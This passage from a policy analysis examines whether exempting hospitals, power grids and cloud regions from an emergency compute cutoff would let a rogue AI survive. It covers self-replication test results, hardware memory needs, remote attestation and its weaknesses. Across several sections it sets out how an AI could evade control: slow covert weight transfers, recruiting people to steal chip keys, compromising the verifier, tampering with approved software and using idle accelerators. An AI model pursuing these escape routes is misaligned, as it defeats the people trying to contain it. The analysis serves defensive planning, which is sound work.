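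If the weights take up 1.05 terabytes, sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and a connection ten times faster would take 14 minutes. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and in that time the slower connection could have sent about 41 copies.

This assumes that the AI can use the whole connection without anybody noticing. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, argues in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that sending even 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each newly hacked machine would be very conspicuous. An AI could hide the transfer better by using only one per cent of the connection, but the transfer would then take nearly ten days. A quick decision is therefore useful even if it doesn't beat the fastest possible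 transfer, because the AI must either move conspicuously or fail to finish in time.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested whether AI models have the skills to relocate, though not whether they can move into a hospital during a cutoff. AISI's *RepliBench* measures skills that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 tests cover four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying itself onto it, and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

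AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The success rate rose from less than 5 per cent for the best model in early 2023 to more than 60 per cent for two leading models by summer 2025. They did best at simplified versions of the early tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order, undetected.

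*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also scores a model's ability to copy itself separately from its ability to keep the copies running. The distinction matters for exemptions because a copy that reaches a hospital's computers is much less dangerous if routine maintenance removes it the next day.

Models did much better at the later stages in 2026. In tests published in May, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told agents to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts and needed only one accelerator. An earlier Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes the research as reportedly the first known demonstration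 of its kind.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with about 5 per cent for Opus 4, released in May 2025. Both models installed Qwen's weights because they couldn't access their own, so neither was copying itself. They were also following instructions, so the results show that they are capable of this but not whether they would choose to do it.

In one test, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt, according to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*. The researchers stopped it after three steps. Each step averaged a little under an hour, and a court would have trouble hearing a case that quickly.

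The researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, and O'Reilly expects the results would look much less alarming in a real company with even moderate monitoring. A hospital might have equally weak security, but the target also needed hardware that could run the model, which many hospital computers lack. A cloud region has plenty of suitable hardware but usually better security. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about an AI escaping human control. A criminal with a genuine account in a spared region could also give a rogue AI access without a break-in.

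### Fourteen accelerators

The best reason to think that a rogue AI could not run in most spared places is that a leading model needs a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters and stores each one in a single byte. Its weights then take up 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes. A common type of accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, and

1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1,

so the weights alone need at least 14 accelerators. These would have only 70 gigabytes left between them for working memory, which the model needs to keep track of the text it is processing. Two servers with eight accelerators each would be more practical, leaving 230 gigabytes. They could run more than one agent, because many agents can share one copy of the weights if there is enough working memory for all of them.

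The table compares this requirement with three places that officials might spare. The comparison is an inference from what these places use computers for, and particular sites could differ.

| | Hospital | Grid control centre | Spared cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely hardware | Ordinary servers, a large archive of scans, perhaps a few accelerators | Ordinary servers, often with duplicates at a backup site | Thousands of ordinary servers and often thousands of accelerators |
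| Could it store the 1.05-terabyte model? | Yes | Probably | Yes, many times over |
| Could it run that model at normal speed? | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Yes, if accelerators stay on |
| Could it run a 27-billion-parameter model? | Perhaps at normal speed, on an accelerator used for scans | Probably, but slowly | Yes |

If officials spare a hospital's own server room, the AI could probably leave a stored copy there but not run the full model at a useful speed. A large teaching hospital might be an exception, because its researchers may have a cluster of accelerators. Exempting that cluster would be hard to justify, since patients can usually wait for research.

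Sparing a whole cloud region provides almost no protection of this kind. Suppose the region has 50,000 accelerators and officials leave on only one in a thousand. Those 50 accelerators could hold three copies of the weights. The limit works only if officials count the accelerators they leave on, so they could cap the capacity of each exemption.

### Smaller, compressed or slower

The figure of 14 accelerators assumes a particular model, stored in a particular way, on accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Some newer accelerators have 192 gigabytes, and six of those could hold the same weights.

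Developers can also reduce the hardware the model needs by compressing it, storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a whole one. The weights then take up 525 gigabytes and fit on seven 80-gigabyte accelerators, so one ordinary eight-accelerator server could run the model. Sending the weights to another site also takes half as long. The compressed model would usually be somewhat less capable, and compressing it much further tends to do more damage.

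A smaller model would need far less. At one byte per parameter, the model that copied itself in Palisade's tests takes up 27 gigabytes, so it could run on a single suitable accelerator that a hospital uses for brain scans. But a large rogue AI can't simply shrink itself to that size. It could train a smaller model to imitate it, which takes computing power and time, or give its instructions to an existing small model, as the Claude and GPT agents did when they installed Qwen. The small model might not pursue the same aims, and would probably be worse at achieving them.

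Small models may soon be able to spread on much weaker hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps for replication but made mistakes when combining them. The more capable Chinese model GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

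Critics object that the experiments don't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The tests also left out some security steps, The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. The first objection matters a great deal for a cutoff, because an AI whose controlling model runs in a data centre stops when the data centre does. Even if small models learn to spread by themselves, Zhou and Freeman expect them to take days to double in number. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

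One of the experiments ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes. An AI could likewise split a model across several spared servers when no single one could run it, though passing data between them would slow the model down. To work out what could run in a hospital, officials therefore have to add up the capacity of all the machines that can communicate with one another, including any at other spared sites.

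Ordinary processors can run large models too, if they have enough memory. A big database server may have 1.5 terabytes, and cloud providers rent out single machines with several terabytes. The main difficulty is speed. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the machine must read the weights used for each token from memory. If an ordinary server reads 300 gigabytes per second, a model that uses all 1,050 gigabytes of its weights needs at least 3.5 seconds per token. A thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, would take about an hour.

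Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If this one used a thirtieth, the same text would take about two minutes. In practice it would take longer, because the processor has to do more than read memory. Turning accelerators off but leaving ordinary processors on, as officials might do by default, would slow a large AI and limit it to machines with very large memories, but would not reliably stop it.

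A slow AI would be at a serious disadvantage against people trying to remove it, since it might take minutes to respond to each thing they did. It could still send a persuasive email or wait for service to return. A hospital's largest server probably has so much memory because the records database needs it, so an AI that took most of that memory would slow down or crash the records system, and the staff would call for help. The AI would be safer on a machine with a terabyte of idle memory, which is more likely to be in a cloud region than in a hospital.

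### Places outside the exemption

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in July 2025, discusses emergency shutdown in an appendix. They would first try to find the hardware the AI is running on and make it harder for the AI to spread, for instance with stricter identity checks at cloud providers and financial services. They consider data centres the easy case and are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers. They suggest further research into options such as shutting down parts of the power grid, weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and cyberweapons.

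An AI in a spared data centre would still be fairly easy to switch off by those standards, because the building has a known address and an operator whom officials can reach. But hospitals need the data centre, so officials would have to move the hospitals' work or accept the harm of stopping it. Both options are bad, but officials would be much worse off if the AI had spread to a hundred thousand home computers without their owners' knowledge.

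A rogue AI could run outside the exempted services, which somewhat weakens the case against exemptions. A model small enough for a TV box or a gaming computer could keep running in people's homes, so cutting off hospitals would do little to contain it. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of this kind, made up of fairly weak agents but hard to eradicate because it is spread over so many devices. A large model could also move to a data centre in a country that hasn't joined the cutoff.

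Exemptions matter most when the AI needs more hardware than it can find in homes and the authorities have shut down nearly all the large data centres it could reach. A spared cloud region might then be the only place it could run at full speed. Leaving a few racks of accelerators on for a hospital therefore becomes more dangerous as the cutoff elsewhere becomes more complete.

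## What attestation can and cannot prove

If officials leave accelerators running for a hospital, they will want to know that the accelerators are running only the hospital's software. Remote attestation, a signed record from the hardware of what it has loaded, can confirm part of this.

### How a machine proves what it has loaded

Attestation starts in the factory, where the chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip or has the chip generate its own. Programs running on the machine should never be able to read this key. The maker also issues a certificate, which lets others confirm that a signature came from one of its chips.

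When the machine starts, a small program built permanently into the hardware computes a hash of the next program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The second program then hashes the third, and so on up to the operating system and the application. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

To check the machine later, a verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. An attacker can't reuse an old report because it contains the wrong nonce. The verifier confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the nonce matches, then compares the measurements with the approved values.

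*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual names for the parties involved in attestation. The IETF published it as an informational document, although people often call it a standard. The table applies its roles to a hospital server that analyses brain scans.

| Role | What it does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The imaging server |
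| Endorser | Vouches for the chip and its key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that genuine software should have | The company that makes the imaging software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A checking service |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for the verifier | The health regulator |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The cloud provider, which can switch the server off |

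With this division of work, the cloud provider only has to trust the verifier and doesn't need to know anything about imaging software. Birkholz and colleagues mention taking a machine out of service as one possible response when it can't show that it is in a good state, so a compute cutoff would apply an existing idea on a very large scale.

### Confidential computing in 2026

Cloud providers mostly offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which also encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the provider's own software can't read it. The main versions for server processors are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, and Arm has a similar design. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an AMD processor's signed report covers the virtual machine's configuration, its initial memory contents and the version of the processor's security firmware.

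Confidential computing came later to accelerators than to processors. Nvidia's H100, the first widely used accelerator to support it, shipped in 2023, and by 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all promoting confidential computing for AI, according to a timeline from Unmitigated Risk. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's system relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust, so a weakness in the processor can undermine the accelerator's attestation too.

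Chip makers designed these features to protect customers from a cloud provider they might not trust. In a cutoff, the memory encryption is partly a drawback, because a provider that can't read a hospital's memory can't search it for a rogue AI. Officials could deal with this by exempting a confidential virtual machine only if they have approved everything it loads, or if the hospital has agreed in advance to let inspectors examine it.

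### An imaging server asks to stay on

Suppose the hospital rents a server with one accelerator for its stroke unit. The imaging program takes a brain scan and returns an estimated probability of stroke and an outline of the affected area. Months before any emergency, the software company sends the regulator hashes of the firmware, the operating system, the program and its two-gigabyte file of model weights. The hospital registers the server's location and the public key that matches the secret key in its chip.

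The weights are a data file that the program opens after the machine has started, so the program has to hash the file and refuse to run if the hash is wrong. If the software company leaves out this check, somebody could replace the weights with another model's and the signed report would look the same.

When the cutoff begins, the provider passes a new nonce from the verifier to every registered server. The imaging server returns its signed report within seconds. The verifier confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip listed in the hospital's registration, that the nonce matches, that the firmware is recent enough and that all the hashes are on the approved list. It then issues a result valid for six hours. The provider leaves the server on and sends another nonce before the result expires.

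The regulator now knows that a genuine chip signed the report after the challenge went out, and that the approved software loaded on that machine when it last started. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that a chip may sign measurements long after the machine took them, and that a nonce alone doesn't reveal how old the measurements are. If the server last restarted in March, this morning's signature may cover measurements from March.

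Restarting the server before the challenge would make the measurements recent and remove any intruder that existed only in memory. A stroke unit could probably spare the server for a few minutes if the hospital arranged the restart between patients, though the unit might reasonably worry that the server wouldn't start again.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report doesn't show what the server is for, because anybody could buy the same chip and load the same imaging software. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that would let only its own laptops onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Registering individual chips distinguishes the hospital's servers from identical ones elsewhere, but a registered server might still be used during the cutoff to analyse scans for a drug trial that could wait.

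Attestation also doesn't cover the scans that the server receives each day, because it measures only programs and weights. An intruder might send a file that exploits a bug in the scoring program and takes control of the server. The stored measurements wouldn't change, because the machine took them when it started, so the server could pass every later challenge while the intruder controlled it.

An imaging server's attestation covers only that server. The server collects scans from an archive and sends results to doctors' workstations, and unless those machines attest too, nobody has checked what is running on them. A rogue AI in the archive could keep using the archive's hardware even though the imaging server had passed.

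Finally, the approved software may be able to run other programs. Server software often includes a command line and a general programming language so that maintenance staff can fix problems. Anyone who logged in could use these tools to start another program, such as a small AI model that fits on the accelerator, and the measurements in the attestation report might not change. The regulator should therefore ask for a version without these tools, even though engineers will find it harder to repair.

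### A scan reader compared with an AI agent

Attestation is most informative about software with a narrow job. Once the regulator knows that the scan reader has loaded and can't run other programs, the regulator knows nearly everything the server is supposed to do. The scan reader may miss a stroke, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as sending an email.

A general AI agent acts on instructions and text that it receives after loading, so the same attested software could be summarising a patient's notes or searching the hospital's network for passwords. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that somebody can manipulate an agent's instructions, steal its credentials or misuse its tools without changing the underlying model. The paper says that an identity check for running software "authenticates the container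 and not the content", a description that also fits attestation well.

If the hospital's assistant uses the model that has gone rogue, attestation may correctly confirm that it does. This helps officials find and stop every registered copy, but it gives them no reason to exempt one.

Developers can attest more of the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the model, the approved tools and a hash of the agent's standing instructions before the agent runs, and blocks the agent if any of them has changed. This would detect a swapped model or rewritten instructions, but not a malicious instruction in a referral letter that the agent reads after the check. The design also doesn't recheck other agents that a request reaches afterwards, and the paper tests it only in a simulation, without signed hardware reports.

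Someone also has to know what the code behind an approved hash does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a company with secret code can prove that a particular version ran, but this doesn't show that the version is safe. The survey describes a possible solution in which a language model inspects the code inside protected hardware and publishes an assessment tied to the code's hash. This might help a regulator with thousands of programs to review, but it would be a poor choice if the reviewing model could itself be the rogue AI.

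Another approach is to keep checking what the software does. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, consider an agent that has valid credentials on a shared supercomputer but has started following an attacker's instructions. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a list of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes, and monitors the agent's requests to the operating system. If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow it down, take away its access or shut it down.

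AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues built, usually in under a second, with no false alarms on the ordinary jobs they tried. Its rules alone caught 75 per cent, and it needed patterns from known attacks to catch the rest. The tests assume that the attacker can't take over the verifier or get administrator control of the machines, but a capable rogue AI might do both. An agent could also do harm while obeying every rule.

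Rules like these would probably work better for the scan reader than for an agent. The regulator could limit the scan reader to reading from one archive and writing to one results system. An agent that answers staff questions needs so much access that a rogue AI could still do a lot without breaking the rules.

### Six premises behind "attestation makes exemptions safe"

The argument that attestation makes exemptions safe depends on six assumptions. The table shows what a rogue AI could gain if each were false.

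| Premise | How it might fail | What a rogue AI could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is sound | A flaw lets somebody forge reports or alter software unseen | Imitation, or cover for relocation into spared machines |
| Signing keys stay secret | Somebody takes a key from a chip or copies it in the factory | Imitation, possibly from many machines |
| The approved values are right | The list contains tampered or outdated software | Imitation using the tampered version, or intrusion through a known flaw |
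| Approved software does only its approved job | It has a bug, or it can run other programs | Intrusion, then relocation if the machine is powerful enough |
| Nobody has compromised the verifier | An attacker controls the service or changes its rules | Imitation and relocation at many sites, and cover for intrusion |
| The system works while networks are down | Nobody can reach the verifier, so staff accept phone calls or old results | Imitation by phone, or intrusion since the last check |

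Suppose each premise has a 95 per cent chance of holding for a particular server, and the chances are independent. All six then hold with a probability of

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

so the argument fails about a quarter of the time. The 95 per cent is invented, and one failure wouldn't necessarily let an AI in. But a capable AI would look for the weakest premise, so its chances might be better than the calculation suggests.

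The claim is therefore too strong, though attestation could still make imitation much harder. To pose as a hospital, a rogue AI would need a registered chip or a forged signature, not just a stolen account. Attestation helps much less against intrusion, because the hospital's genuine server passes the check even if an intruder has broken into it.

### Breaking the hardware by hand

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the guarantees of the main confidential-computing products. They broke the protections of recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They obtained an Intel signing key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no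 protection.

Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks fall outside what its products are meant to resist. AMD took the same view of SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025), which found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair its current chips with a software update. AMD has sometimes done more than its policy requires, and it released protections against a different attack that needed physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

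The vendors' position makes some sense for an ordinary cloud customer, who relies on the provider for physical security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at a Google data centre. But a hospital's own server room may have only a keypad lock.

This kind of attack would be very hard for an AI without human help, because somebody has to physically handle the machine. Few rogue AIs are likely to control a robot that can do the work. The AI would have to pay, deceive or threaten a person, which takes time and creates a witness. During a cutoff it might have only hours to do this, while losing its own compute.

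A rogue AI could recruit the person earlier, however. The agent in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues already collects money through false consulting fees, and a technician might believe that a well-paid job was routine maintenance. The technician might not have to enter the hospital. Once Chuang and colleagues had an Intel key, they could sign false reports about other machines, so the AI might need only one person with a genuine processor at home.

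The defence, which Chuang and colleagues recommend, is to accept only particular chips in known places. In the hospital example, a key stolen from an unregistered chip would be useless because the verifier also checks the registration. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chip maker's signature with one from the data-centre operator, and notes that Intel has announced an endorsement of a machine's ownership. An attacker would then have to tamper with a chip already in a guarded building or corrupt the operator's records.

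### Flaws that software can reach

A rogue AI could exploit some weaknesses without physical access, and these are probably a greater threat in a cutoff than weaknesses that require it. Exploiting several recent flaws in processor security requires administrator control of the machine, and OpenAI's agents took full control of one of Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker with administrator rights undermine the integrity of a protected virtual machine on some recent processors. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another integrity weakness, which an attacker could exploit by controlling the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* reports that a 2026 flaw in the reference code for Trusted Platform Modules, the security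 components in many computers, could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify attestation keys.

Updates can fix many such flaws, and a verifier can require them because the signed report includes the firmware version. AMD had corrected the firmware for its main server processors by mid-December 2025, four months before it published the routing flaw. But if the regulator hadn't raised the minimum version on its list, its verifier would have kept accepting vulnerable machines. Raising the minimum also cuts off hospitals that haven't updated. The regulator should probably announce a deadline for each update and give hospitals a few weeks to install it, although their machines would stay vulnerable until they did.

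Updates won't always be enough. Shen and Qin used only software to forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version on an older generation of AMD processors. AMD's specialist saw no need for action because the attack relied on a flaw the company had already disclosed. A regulator could refuse to exempt work run on those processors, as long as hospitals could run it elsewhere.

### The approved list, the verifier and the network

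The approved list can be wrong even when all the hardware works. A rogue AI might tamper with the imaging company's software before the company computes its hashes. The regulator would then approve the tampered version, and every hospital that installed it would pass attestation. This route is realistic, since an agent in AISI's tests tried to tamper with a public software project. The regulator could ask a second team to build the program from its source code and compare hashes, but somebody would still have to read the source code to check it for tampering.

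The verifier is an even more attractive target, because a single service might decide which machines stay on across the whole country. An AI that controlled it could approve its own machines. It could also reject hospitals' machines, and officials facing thousands of wards without computers might give up on attestation and exempt whole cloud regions. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can ask the verifier to attest to its own software first. This helps, but the relying party then has to trust whatever it uses to check the verifier. Requiring approval from two verifiers run by different organisations would make a takeover harder, but hospitals' machines would stop whenever either verifier broke down.

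Breakdowns in attestation are likely because the cutoff may sever networks or shut down the region where the verifier runs. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver attestation results. In the background-check model, the provider forwards the server's evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer. In the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier in advance and shows it when asked.

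Passports suit a cutoff better because the server can still use one when the verifier is unreachable. But the regulator must decide how long they last. If a passport lasts 24 hours, a hospital can get through a day without the verifier, but an AI that breaks in just after a check also has a day before the next one, which may not reveal it. As with expiring chip licences, shorter limits contain an intruder better but make faults more harmful.

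A data centre could instead have its own verifier on site, since the relying party and the verifier can be the same machine. The local verifier would need copies of the approved list and the chip makers' certificates. AMD normally distributes its certificates online, so a verifier that hadn't saved them might be unable to check a server that should pass. Officials could test for this by disconnecting a data centre for an afternoon and having its servers attest.

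### Equipment that cannot attest

Many machines in hospitals and power grids can't attest. A hospital scanner may stay in use for more than a decade, and the protective relays in a substation for longer, so much of this equipment is older than attestation technology. Other machines have processors too simple to measure their own software securely. There seems to be no good count of how many machines without attestation essential services depend on.

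A strict rule that machines must attest or be switched off would do the most harm to hospitals that can't afford new equipment. Officials would probably have to exempt older machines by location and limit what they could do. One way to limit a machine such as an old scanner is to put a newer computer, called a gateway, between it and the rest of the network. The gateway can attest to its own software and pass only the traffic the scanner needs, such as images going to the archive, but it can't prove what the scanner is running.

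Relocation is less worrying here because much of this equipment is too small to run an AI. A relay, for example, can't store a terabyte of weights. The ordinary computer that controls an old scanner might have room for an agent's harness, but the gateway could stop the harness from contacting its model. Intrusion is still a danger because a small program that an AI left behind could keep tampering with a relay without further instructions. Engineers would need to inspect the most important devices by hand or reload their software from a copy made before the emergency.

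### Checking the answers by recomputing them

A regulator that doesn't want to rely entirely on the chip can also test the server's output. The imaging server records each scan and its score, and an inspector runs the approved model on a random sample of the scans using a separate computer. If the scores match, the approved model almost certainly produced the sampled results. A forged signature wouldn't help a substitute model pass, because the substitute would still have to give the same scores.

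Suppose some other model produces a share *f* of the scores, and the inspector picks *n* at random. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the scores have been replaced, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one replaced score. If only one score in a thousand has been replaced, the chance falls to about 26 per cent.

For large language models, the matching is harder because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On a real server, the order can depend on how many requests it is handling. A tiny difference in a total can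 change one word of the model's output, which can then change the rest of the text.

By late 2025, engineers could remove much of this variation. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a model can give identical results if the hardware and software stay the same, so a checker can rerun it and look for an exact match. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a method of this kind. The method proposed in *LLM-42* generates text quickly, then checks it with a more consistent calculation and goes back if the two results disagree.

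Exact matching is still fragile. *EigenAI* (2026) relies on it to settle disputes about whether a company ran the right model, and warns that even a one-bit difference would make an honest result hard to tell from a dishonest one. *DiFR* instead tries to verify outputs while allowing some variation, which matters because hospitals and inspectors will often have different accelerators. Allowing more variation, however, might make it easier for a rogue model to go undetected. The scan reader is easier to check because the inspector can accept two scores that differ by a thousandth, and the difference can't affect later text because there is none.

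Checking a language model's answers can take much less computing than generating them, because the checker already has the finished text to read. A model usually reads text three to ten times as fast as it writes, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). If reading is five times as fast and the inspector samples 5 per cent of the answers, the check needs about 1 per cent of the original computing. The same paper considers attackers who smuggle out a model's weights by altering how it generates its answers, so recomputing the answers could also help to detect an AI that was preparing to relocate.

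But recomputation only checks the answers the server returns. If the imaging server analyses 300 scans a day at ten seconds each, it is busy for 50 minutes. A rogue AI could use the accelerator for the other 23 hours, and every score would still be correct. The cloud provider would be more likely to notice this from the accelerator's overnight power use.

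## Smaller exemptions, and when an exemption is worth its risk

Officials could switch off the stroke unit's accelerator, so that a rogue AI couldn't use it while it sat idle, and have radiologists read the scans themselves. The scanner, the archive and the doctors' screens would keep working, because they need only ordinary computers. The hospital might be slower to spot strokes, but its exemption would cover much less hardware.

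Other safeguards limit how long an exemption lasts, or which other machines an exempt machine can contact. The entries in this table are inferences from how each safeguard works, since nobody appears to have tried these safeguards in a compute cutoff.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder for a rogue AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to manual or non-AI work | Relocation, and intrusion through the hospital's own AI. Imitation too, as fewer workloads are exempt | Slower work, and staff have to stay in practice |
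| Replacing the suspect model | Intrusion, if the suspect model was the way in | Testing and paying for a second model |
| Dedicated machines without accelerators | Relocation, and imitation by other tenants | More expensive machines, with less cover for breakdowns |
| Fixed network connections | Intrusion from outside, and relocation | Blocks useful connections that nobody listed |
| Caps on spared capacity | Relocation | Less room for a sudden rise in patients |
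| Exemptions that lapse | Imitation, and long stays after relocation | Staff time, and the danger of a missed renewal |
| Restarting from clean copies | Intrusion and relocation | Hours of interruption |
| Rehearsal | Nothing directly, but it reveals which other safeguards work | Disruption to care |

### Working without the AI

Before the current debate about kill switches, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advised AI developers to agree with safety-critical customers on fallback plans in case a model became unavailable. The developer might keep serving a pre-approved list of customers or go back to an earlier model, or customers might switch to software without AI or to human operators. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to require these plans.

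They illustrated this with two invented cases. In one, a company limits how many requests its customers can send each hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies on its approved list. In the other, attackers are using a leaked model to trick a company's own model into giving out dangerous information. The company considers letting approved customers keep access, but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. Instead, it withdraws its model from everyone and gives safety-critical customers priority help in switching to weaker systems or human operators.

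O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models that a developer can withdraw, so their methods wouldn't stop a rogue AI running on machines it had rented itself. But a hospital could use the same fallbacks during a compute cutoff.

Falling back to manual work requires people who can still do it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, so few customers had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people use AI in more sensitive jobs. A hospital that has used AI for five years may no longer have enough radiologists at night. It could keep staff in practice by having them read some scans unaided every month, though this would use up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

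Replacing the suspect model with an unrelated one would let the hospital keep using AI. The hospital would have to test the replacement before the emergency and probably pay for two contracts. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that large companies can generally afford a wide range of models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. Replacement also does little to stop a rogue AI from moving to the exempted accelerators. They stay on, so a rogue AI that got in could load its own weights.

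### Fewer machines, fixed connections and shorter exemptions

If the hospital has dedicated machines, the cloud provider can switch off all other tenants' machines. The hospital's machines should have no accelerators and little more memory than the records system needs, because a large model could run in spare memory, though slowly. The hospital pays more for machines it doesn't share. It also loses some protection against breakdowns, because the provider can't move the hospital's work to just any free server.

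Engineers can then block every network connection a server doesn't need. A hospital records server, for example, needs to reach only the wards, the login service, a backup site and perhaps a laboratory. With the other connections blocked, an AI in another city could no longer steer the server directly with a stolen login, and an agent's harness on the server couldn't contact a model elsewhere. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, because stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough.

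The blocking has to happen on separate equipment, such as the telecoms carrier's, because an intruder who controlled the server could change its settings. A permitted connection can still carry an attack, for instance from a laboratory the AI has broken into. Engineers will also forget to permit some connections, and hospitals will need new ones when they take in each other's patients in a crisis, so somebody must be able to open a connection at short notice, preferably with a second person's approval.

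Caps on accelerators and incoming data limit a rogue AI's ability to relocate to exempt sites, even if it gains access to them. Officials can allow fewer accelerators than the suspect model needs, in total across all exempt sites that can reach one another. They can also limit how much data each site receives. If a hospital can receive only 10 gigabytes a day from outside, bringing in 1.05 terabytes of weights takes 105 days. A 27-gigabyte model would still arrive within three days, and the limit doesn't help if the weights were already there before the cutoff. The data limit could also delay large scans from other hospitals.

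If exemptions lapse unless renewed, officials get regular chances to catch an impostor, as they would with expiring chip licences. If 2,000 hospitals each need a ten-minute check every day, about 14 staff must be on duty at all times. Checks every six hours would need about 56. Software could renew the exemptions instead, but an identity check wouldn't reveal an intruder. A missed renewal shouldn't shut down an intensive care unit without warning. The provider could phone the hospital first, then block its outside connections, and switch off machines only if nobody could vouch for them.

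Reloading a server from a clean copy can remove an intruder that an ordinary restart would leave on the disk. Engineers erase the server, install software from a copy that predates the intrusion, and restore the patients' data. Choosing a clean copy is hard when nobody knows when the AI got in. Services Australia didn't learn of the Medicare breach for 12 weeks, so a month-old copy could have included an intruder's files. Engineers also have to change the passwords, or the AI could log in again. This may take hours, so the hospital would want a second server to take over.

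Rehearsal can show whether these arrangements work. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what people need to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check the result. A hospital and its cloud provider can settle many of the practical details in a rehearsal, and measure how long the wards can manage on paper. The rehearsal would slow care for a day, with some risk to patients if a system doesn't come back on.

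A hospital that can afford only two of these safeguards should probably remove accelerators from its exemption and keep its network connections fixed, because both can work even if nobody has noticed the AI.

### Should these services use AI at all?

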